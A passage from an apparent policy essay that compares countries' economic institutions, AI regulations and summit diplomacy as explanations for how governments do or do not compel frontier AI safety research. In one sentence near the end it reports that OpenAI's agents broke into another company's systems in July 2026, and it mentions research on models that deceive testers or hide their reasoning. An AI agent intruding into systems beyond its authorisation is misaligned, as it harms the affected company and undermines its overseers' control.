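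Officials can also get information in ways that do not depend on the kind of economy. The economist Arthur Diamond, quoted in a profile of Mazzucato by the IMF (2020), says that government decision-makers will be less immersed in a problem than entrepreneurs and will lack detailed information. Hall and Soskice held a similar view, and it fairly describes the Commerce Department in June. But the European Commission can demand a model's weights and test the model itself, and Britain's institute hired people who had worked at the developers. A government without close ties to industry can use hiring or legal powers to get some of the knowledge that German officials get from associations.

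A government can require something without knowing much. The Commerce Department had only one company's tip about a flaw in Fable 5, yet it obtained a promise of computing power. A minimum spending rule would similarly require little information. But without information, officials cannot tell whether the research is any good. The step about information and sanctions is therefore right if it refers to useful research, but too strong if it refers to any research at all.

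Good information and strong sanctions are not enough to make a government require safety research either. Korea's science ministry and China's internet regulator have better information and stronger sanctions than most, yet the Korean ministry scores teams on how capable their models are, and the Chinese regulator asks mostly about content. The kind of economy may explain more here than it does anywhere else. A developmental state attaches conditions to its support in order to get growth, so a ministry that wants a national model will ask how capable the model is. That would explain why governments with strong levers leave safety out.

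### Tonev's two cases

The closest anyone has come to applying this theory to AI rules is Tonev's (2024) *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation*, which compares documents from the American federal government and China's central government. The American documents were a risk management framework, a non-binding "Blueprint" for an AI bill of rights, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. The Chinese documents were binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. Tonev concluded that China had moved ahead with binding rules while America relied more on markets, ethical principles and voluntary promises, and that this difference corresponds to "state-permeated" capitalism in China and liberal capitalism in America.

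The description was fair when Tonev wrote it. But it is weak evidence that the kind of economy caused the difference, because the two countries also differ in their political systems, courts, censorship and much else, any of which could have produced the same contrast. Tonev compared the texts of the rules, but tracing how officials and companies arrived at them would have given better evidence of the cause.

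Two cases can still illustrate what the theory would look like if it were true, and one well-chosen case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. Some cases that Tonev left out, or that came later, do count against a strict version of the theory. California has binding rules for frontier developers, even though the United States is the standard example of a liberal economy. Tonev also excluded military and national-security matters, which is sensible in a short paper, but the power that the US government used against Anthropic in 2026 came from that area of law.

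A rule can be binding without requiring research. China's rules are stricter than America's, but they do little more to make companies learn something new about controlling their models.

### Nine countries

Comparing more countries helps a little. On a plain reading of the theory, a liberal economy would leave research to firms, with grants, general disclosure laws and the courts in the background. A coordinated economy would work through associations and negotiated standards, and a developmental one would attach conditions to public support. The last column of the table compares these expectations with each country's strongest lever.

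| Country and kind of economy | Main funder of safety research | Strongest lever | What it compels | Did the theory predict the lever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (liberal) | Developers, then donors | Export controls | Tests and disclosure, by private bargain | No |
| Britain (liberal) | Government | Grant conditions | Research from grant-holders, nothing from developers | Yes |
| Canada (liberal) | Government | Grant conditions | Research from grant-holders, nothing from developers | Yes |
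| Germany (coordinated) | Government and firms together | EU AI Act | Tests and disclosure | No |
| France (in between) | Government and large firms | EU AI Act | Tests and disclosure | No clear prediction |
| South Korea (developmental) | Government | Supply of chips | Tests of ability, nothing on safety | Yes |
| Japan (coordinated, once developmental) | Government | Official guidance | Nothing | No |
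| China (state-permeated) | Government, through universities | Registration of chatbots | Tests, mostly of content, and disclosure | Roughly |
| Singapore (unclassified) | Government | None over frontier developers | Nothing | No clear prediction |

As a rough guess, the theory does no better than chance. It gets three countries right and a fourth roughly right, gets three wrong, and makes no clear prediction for two. The successes in Britain and Canada are also weak evidence for the theory, since every country in the table gives research grants and those two have no stronger lever. These judgements also come after the event, and someone determined to save the theory could call the AI Act a kind of negotiated standard and move Germany into the "yes" column.

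The theory works best for South Korea, where the government's power over companies comes from what it gives them. But no lever in the fourth column compels a frontier developer to do safety research, whatever the kind of economy. The theory is about differences between countries, so it cannot explain something they all share. The economics of research can, since developers everywhere have the same weak reason to pay for findings that help their rivals and the public.

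### Other explanations

The location of developers explains some of what the kind of economy does not. A government can most easily regulate a company whose staff, offices and computers are in the country. But a government with a national champion also has a reason to regulate it lightly, as France and Germany sought to do when they opposed binding rules in 2023. The European Union as a whole has hardly any frontier developers but has the strongest statutory powers over them.

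Europe's power comes from the size of its market. Britain and Canada have far smaller markets and have passed no such law. Japan and South Korea are richer markets than most, but their AI laws carry almost no penalties for foreign developers. Together, market size and the lack of a leading domestic developer fit these cases better than the kind of economy does. They do not fit the US government's order in June, which shut off one of the best models made by the country's own world-leading developers.

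National-security law explains that order. The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic because Congress had given it wide powers over exports, and governments in both liberal and state-led economies have such powers. Security concerns also help explain why Britain's institute tests for hacking and weapons, and why Chinese regulators care so much about political speech. Security law is limited, though, because officials use it against dangers they already suspect. They can order a company to stop, but the law gives them no obvious way to make it study how often its models deceive their testers.

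The political system seems to affect how quickly a government acts on AI more than what it does. The British and Chinese governments both acted within months in 2023, while the American Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI. But a government that can act quickly does not always do so. Labour has had a large majority in Britain since 2024 and has not introduced the AI bill it promised. The political system is also not fully separate from the kind of economy as an explanation, since in Stewart Wood's account it affects how far firms trust a government's promises.

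The party in power matters a great deal in the United States. Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to make companies share information about their frontier models. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but by the summer of 2026 his administration was deciding when OpenAI could release a model. America's kind of economy did not change in those three years, so it cannot explain these changes in policy, though it may explain why neither president asked Congress for a licensing system. Party cannot explain the last change, which happened within one presidency and followed a large improvement in what the models could do. In Britain, the Conservatives founded the AI Safety Institute, and Labour kept it but did not give it legal powers.

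Nine countries are too few to separate this many explanations, especially when several of them tend to occur together. Pairs of countries that share one feature and differ in another are more informative. Britain and the United States have the same kind of economy but differ in who pays for safety research and in what the government can do to a developer. Ireland and Germany have different kinds of economy, which Hall and Soskice class as liberal and coordinated respectively, and many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. But because both countries belong to the EU's single market, their governments rely on the same office in Brussels for the safety of the largest models, and that office can fine a developer or recall its model.

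## How innovation systems shape international agreements on AI

Ireland and Germany can both rely on the AI Office because their governments agreed to share it. Other countries without frontier developers would need some agreement with the countries that have them. A country's innovation system may affect what its government will agree to, since governments tend to refuse rules that would damage the institutions their firms depend on. It may also affect whether the government can keep promises about a company's behaviour, since that requires the power to make the company comply.

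### What governments want

Hall and Soskice argued that a government judges an international rule partly by whether the rule would protect or undermine its firms' institutional advantages. They relied on the political scientist Orfeo Fioretos, who studied the negotiations before the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the European Union. Britain refused to join the other members' agreement on workers' rights and social policy. Fioretos traced this and many of Britain's other disputes with them to its efforts to protect the institutions of its liberal market economy.

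*How and why institutional advantages are preserved in a global economy*, an earlier study by Fioretos, compared Britain with Sweden. Both governments wanted to cooperate with the rest of Europe, but they wanted different European institutions for industrial and social policy because their own economies worked differently. *Creative Reconstructions* (Fioretos, 2011) extended the comparison to Britain, France and Germany over six decades.

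Hall and Soskice expected the same concern to affect the design of international agencies. They expected coordinated economies to want agencies that can make deals with business associations, and liberal economies to be wary of any agency strong enough to interfere with markets. By their reasoning, the American government would resist an international body with power over AI companies, while Germany would prefer one that works through standards committees.

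In 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the country had sought exemptions for private companies. A treaty that mostly restrained governments was much easier for the United States to accept.

The argument is less convincing as a general rule. Within a year, a new American president had turned against most international work on AI safety, although the country still had the same kind of economy. Hall and Soskice accept that governments can misjudge a rule's effects and that other motives matter too. This is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any surprising position could count as a misjudgement.

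### What governments can deliver

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares a head of government to someone playing at two tables at once, with foreign leaders at one and legislators, officials and interest groups at the other. An agreement lasts only if the people at both tables accept it. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

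A small win-set makes agreement less likely but can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate would never accept a proposal. It also creates a risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government wants to keep its word but cannot get its own side to go along. Other countries often cannot distinguish this from voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from cheating.

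Approval at home can take forms other than a vote. Putnam's example is a government that promises the International Monetary Fund spending cuts that its unions then refuse to accept. Frontier developers are in a similar position because they hold the model weights, the computers and the staff. A government that promises safety research on their behalf therefore needs either their cooperation or a sanction they fear.

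Putnam's main case, the 1978 Bonn summit, was a success. West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to remove controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. All three largely kept their promises, even though Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did and he could have backed out. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were asking for, and the summit helped that minority win.

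Such minorities exist in AI. Anthropic's chief executive has asked Congress to require independent testing, and several British parliamentary committees want a regulator. But Carter could lift the oil price controls himself, as he eventually did, whereas existing law doesn't let an American president order every frontier developer to do safety research.

### Who writes the standards

Much international agreement on technology happens in committees of engineers. Two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write most of the world's product standards. In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) tried to explain why American and European firms felt differently about this way of setting standards. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed firms in the United States, Germany, Britain, Spain and Sweden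 that made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel. About a third responded, 1,385 in all.

| Share of firms that | American | European |
|---|---|---|
| expect standards to become more international | 87% | 95% |
| think standards should be mainly international | 52% | 93% |
| often ask their national standards body to step in for them | 3% | 16% |
| know about a new standard by the last stage at which they can change it | under 70% | 83% |

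Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to how well each country's standards system fits the international one. ISO and IEC let one body represent each country, and their drafts go through fixed stages that rarely reopen. To influence a standard, a country's firms need to hear about it early and agree on a position. European countries usually have a single national standards body that informs firms and combines their views. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which earn money by selling their own standards and share news from ISO and IEC only with their members. American firms were also more likely than European ones to report that the first draft of an international standard differed from what they already did.

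American standards bodies had another explanation. According to AICGS (2011), a Washington institute that studies German-American relations, they complained that European countries voted as a bloc, with many votes against America's one. Bloc voting may well have helped Europe in close votes, but it does not easily explain why American firms heard about new standards later, since voting comes at the end of the process. However, the survey covered firms' opinions and experience, not who won particular disputes.

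This is the best evidence that domestic institutions affect international rules, but it does not support a division between liberal and coordinated economies. Britain is liberal but has a single national standards body, which puts it on the European side. The pattern also reverses in finance. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), in which Büthe and Mattli summarise their book, reports that American interests tend to prevail in international accounting standards because American institutions fit the accounting board better.

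The finding may not hold for AI. None of the five industries made software, and software companies often settle standards through the market or in small consortia. ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on AI since 2017, and the American national body provides its secretariat, so American firms probably hear about new work early. The committee's best-known standard, from 2023, covers how an organisation should manage AI, but not how to find out whether a model deceives its testers. Most people who could write a standard for detecting such deception work for frontier developers or for the institutes that test their models, and a well-organised national body cannot supply expertise that its members lack.

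China is a useful test because it combines a centralised standards system with companies that train very capable models. If Büthe and Mattli are right, China should do well in this committee. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* describes China's rise at ISO and IEC as a whole. Finding out whether Chinese engineers have also shaped the AI standards would require a study of individual drafts.

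### From Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised the risk of serious, even catastrophic, harm from advanced AI. A smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, then agreed on testing before release. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. China's vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology open source, as most leading Chinese developers now do with their models.

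Britain organised the testing agreement but could not make American companies hand over their models, and within a year its institute had failed to get some of them. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the companies made the promises themselves. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, with no penalty for failing to do so.

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China did not join, and its own association of institutes started a few months later. The network was a promising place to agree on research because its members employed people who understood safety tests. But most of the institutes had no power over developers, so they could make promises only about their own work.

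The purpose of this cooperation then shifted. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, used the Paris summit to criticise "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign its final statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* observed that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. Both countries removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and Britain replaced it with "security". The American institute's new duties included guarding against what the government called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, even though it belonged to an international safety network. In December 2025 the members renamed that network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

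Kraus argues that the Trump administration was a major cause of this retreat but not the only one. France had begun planning its summit around AI's opportunities before Trump's election, partly because it now had Mistral to protect. That fits Hall and Soskice only loosely, because France was defending one company's prospects more than a way of organising its economy.

The Delhi summit of February 2026 shows how governments can reach an agreement when it commits them to little. Its declaration was voluntary, and both the United States and China endorsed it. That same week, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

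The UN set up a scientific panel of 40 experts in 2025 to summarise research on AI each year. It has no power over companies and does not fund experiments. Even so, when the General Assembly approved its members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that rival groups led by the G7 and by China could create separate standards, and that new UN bodies could prove ineffective.

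Trump restated the American position on 19 November 2026, telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The United States could therefore sign only an agreement that does not look like regulation, at least until the administration changes its position or leaves office.

### Shanghai and Manchester

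China proposed a world AI organisation in 2025 and founded one in 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States, Britain and the EU are not members.

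The agreement commits the organisation to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), China's president, Xi Jinping, presents the organisation as a response to calls from the Global South, mostly poorer countries that want access to the technology and a say in its rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also praised it, saying a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

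WAICO suits the Chinese government because it is an organisation of states, its headquarters are in China, and its stated aims do not threaten any Chinese institution. It could also help Chinese companies find customers. Its weakness is that the other members have very little control over how anyone trains an advanced model, since China is the only founder with several frontier developers. For now, those members can contribute legitimacy and perhaps demand. China could use the organisation to publish its developers' safety tests or open its state laboratory to foreign researchers, but the members have announced no such plan.

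Britain has one of the best public testing institutes but no power to compel a developer. In 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, which Burnham hopes will agree to the Manchester Compact. The compact would be based on the four principles he put to MPs, which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls guardrails. The principle on openness also asks developers to report incidents quickly.

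The G20 is a better place to negotiate an agreement on AI safety research than WAICO or the institute network, because the United States, China, the EU, South Korea and Japan all belong to it. But its members work by consensus, and its declarations do not bind them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. A text mild enough for both to accept would probably resemble the Delhi declaration.

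Governments could deliver some of the guardrails much more easily than others. Most of the countries with AI developers already have some rule on reporting incidents, although the American rules come from individual states. Independent checks are harder to deliver. The European Commission can impose them, the American government has asked six companies to hire auditors, and the British government can only ask companies to accept checks.

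No one can yet meet the guardrail on human control. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the British institute as finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Experts who used today's methods would be checking developers against methods the institute itself considers inadequate. The compact therefore needs a way to pay for better ones, which the four guardrails do not include. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami this month, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, which may be the most useful part of the plan.

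### A tenth of research compute

Negotiators could go much further and write this clause: "Each party shall ensure that every frontier developer in its jurisdiction spends at least a tenth of its research compute on safety research." Research compute means the computing power a company uses to develop models rather than serve customers. No government has proposed this wording, but the rule is simple and would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

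| Party | Who signs | Who measures | Who punishes | Easiest work to relabel as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, with 67 senators if it is a treaty | CAISI, or auditors the companies hire | Nobody, until Congress passes a penalty | Safeguards for a product about to launch |
| European Union | The Council of member states, with the European Parliament's consent | The AI Office | The Commission, once lawmakers add the duty to the AI Act | Reliability work done in American data centres |
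| South Korea | The president, with the National Assembly's consent | The science ministry | The same ministry, by withholding chips | Work on factual accuracy, which its contest already rewards |
| China | The government, with ratification by the legislature's standing committee | No obvious single agency | The internet regulator, by suspending a service | Tests of political content |

The United States has the most developers and the weakest means of making them comply. The president could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but such an agreement would not normally let officials fine a company. Export controls could frighten a developer into compliance, as they did with Anthropic, though a court might object to officials using them to enforce a research budget. Companies that spent a tenth on safety research because a statute required it would also face much less antitrust risk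 than companies that agreed on the figure among themselves.

The EU could probably punish a violation most heavily, since its fines rise with a company's worldwide turnover. But its commitments would apply mainly to other countries' companies. The AI Office could demand records from an American developer but could not easily check them against the developer's computers in Texas. The American government might also treat the demand as a trade dispute. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital rules that he considered unfair to American firms.

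South Korea is the easiest case because the ministry knows how many chips it lends to each team and can take them back. However, it would need more than six testers, and it would be policing a contest in which it wants its own teams to catch up with foreign rivals. China could probably impose the clause faster than anyone, but it would find it harder to persuade other governments that it had done so. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so even an honest official might count content control and network defence as safety research.

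Relabelling would be a problem everywhere. Suppose a developer uses 40 units of computing power to serve customers and 60 for research, and must spend a tenth of its research compute on safety. It owes 6 units of safety research and now does 2. It could add 4 units of new work. It could also comply without changing any of its work, either by reclassifying 3 units spent on reducing false answers and 1 spent on fixing security holes as safety research, or by moving 40 units of work on its next commercial model into a "product development" budget. The budget change would cut its research compute to 20 units, so it would owe only the 2 units it already does.

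Inspectors could catch the first trick without reading every project. If two-thirds of the claimed safety work is relabelled and the projects are of similar size, five projects picked at random would all be genuine only about once in 243 tries. This works if the company's records are complete and the inspectors can recognise a relabelled project. Some projects would be hard to judge. For example, training a model to follow instructions more exactly makes it easier to control and also easier to sell, so the company's engineers could in good faith call it either safety work or product development.

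Each government would also have a reason to be lenient with its own companies. If the American figures looked doubtful, China could not tell whether Washington was cheating or had failed to get accurate figures from its developers, and Chinese companies would ask why they should keep paying. What Putnam calls voluntary and involuntary defection would therefore do equal damage here.

A limit on total computing power would be easier to check, because chips, electricity and data centres are easier to observe than the purpose of an experiment. It might also do more good. In Gan's scenario, limiting research into stronger models lowered the chance of catastrophe far more than extra safety research did. But a limit on computing power would directly constrain the companies that the American and Chinese governments most want to succeed, so its win-set is probably smaller still.

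### Easier agreements

A jointly funded research project would require nothing of developers, and governments could fund it without any company's consent. Each government would pay a share, perhaps in proportion to its national income, and an international staff would choose the questions and publish the answers. The project would not threaten any country's institutions, since liberal economies already fund basic research and Germany could take part through Helmholtz or Fraunhofer.

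Rival governments have cooperated on research before. At their Geneva summit in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan backed a joint fusion project that became ITER, a reactor under construction in France whose members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU. The members mostly contribute parts made by their own firms, so their contributions also support their own industries. This arrangement is one reason ITER is many years late. Cooperation was easier on fusion than it is on AI because no company was about to sell a reactor.

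The British-led Alignment Project, whose funders include Canadian organisations and AI developers, is a small example of countries jointly funding AI safety research. A larger project would have to decide whether to include China. Scientists from China and the United States helped to write the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities for AI safety, so there is probably enough common ground for a shared agenda. Research on how models hide their reasoning would be a safer start than tests of hacking or weapons, which would teach each side more about using AI for attacks. Lawyers might still worry about American rules that treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export.

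Like all outside researchers, the project's members would lack the weights of the most capable models. They could train a large model of their own, at great expense, or ask developers to repeat the most important experiments. Free-riding would also continue, since a country that paid nothing could read the results. Free-riding matters less among countries than among companies, because the sums are small for a large economy and governments value the prestige of taking part.

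Shared test methods would cost even less. Büthe and Mattli note that American and European regulators use different crash-test dummies, so a carmaker has to run two sets of tests to sell in both markets. AI developers are starting to face the same problem. When the institute network launched, its members tested the same Llama model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. Agreeing on a method would let one country rely on another's tests, and developers would have to prepare for only one set.

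Trade law requires members of the World Trade Organization to base their technical rules on international standards where they can, which gives product standards extra force. But that duty applies to goods, and most people use AI models as an online service, so it may not help much. Shared methods are also limited to what is already known, so they would work best alongside a joint project to develop new methods.

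Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that governments draft stricter treaty frameworks and modules now, including "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that they can adopt them quickly when a crisis shifts opinion. The Bonn case suggests that this could work where a faction at home already wants the policy. The events of summer 2026 are a reason for some caution. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, the United States responded with a voluntary accord with American companies. This may be because no international text was ready, or because a stricter agreement would take a larger shock.

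### Rivalry between the United States and China

Domestic institutions may matter much less than this implies. Each of the two leading countries in AI fears that the other will use any pause to get ahead, and each has formed its own group of partner countries. China is outside the institute network, and America is outside WAICO. In 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI that surpasses people at every task. In September 2026 China dismissed American proposals to slow down as fearmongering. On this view, the rivalry is enough to predict that a strict treaty will fail, without knowing how German firms share research or who funds Canadian grants.

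Rivalry clearly explains which countries group together, and it probably explains why neither the United States nor China will accept a limit on its strongest models. It explains changes over time less well. The two countries were also rivals under President Biden, yet he and Xi agreed that people and not AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China supported an American resolution on AI at the UN. Rivalry also explains little about relations among allies. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Canada have held summits for several years without China's veto, and they have not agreed on a single binding duty to do safety research. The United States has fought the EU's digital rules about as hard as it has fought anything from Beijing.

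The history of arms control is a better guide than either theory alone. The United States and the Soviet Union were fiercer rivals than America and China are now, but in 1972 they agreed to limit their missile launchers. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, and each government could carry out the agreement because it owned its own missiles. They limited launchers rather than warheads partly because satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. By contrast, private companies own most AI models, and satellites cannot show what a training run is for.

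If the United States and China trusted each other, they could probably agree on shared tests and a joint laboratory within a year or two. But a clause requiring developers to use a tenth of their research compute for safety research would still need an American statute, an agency with the power to inspect developers' records, and a definition of safety research that engineers could not evade.
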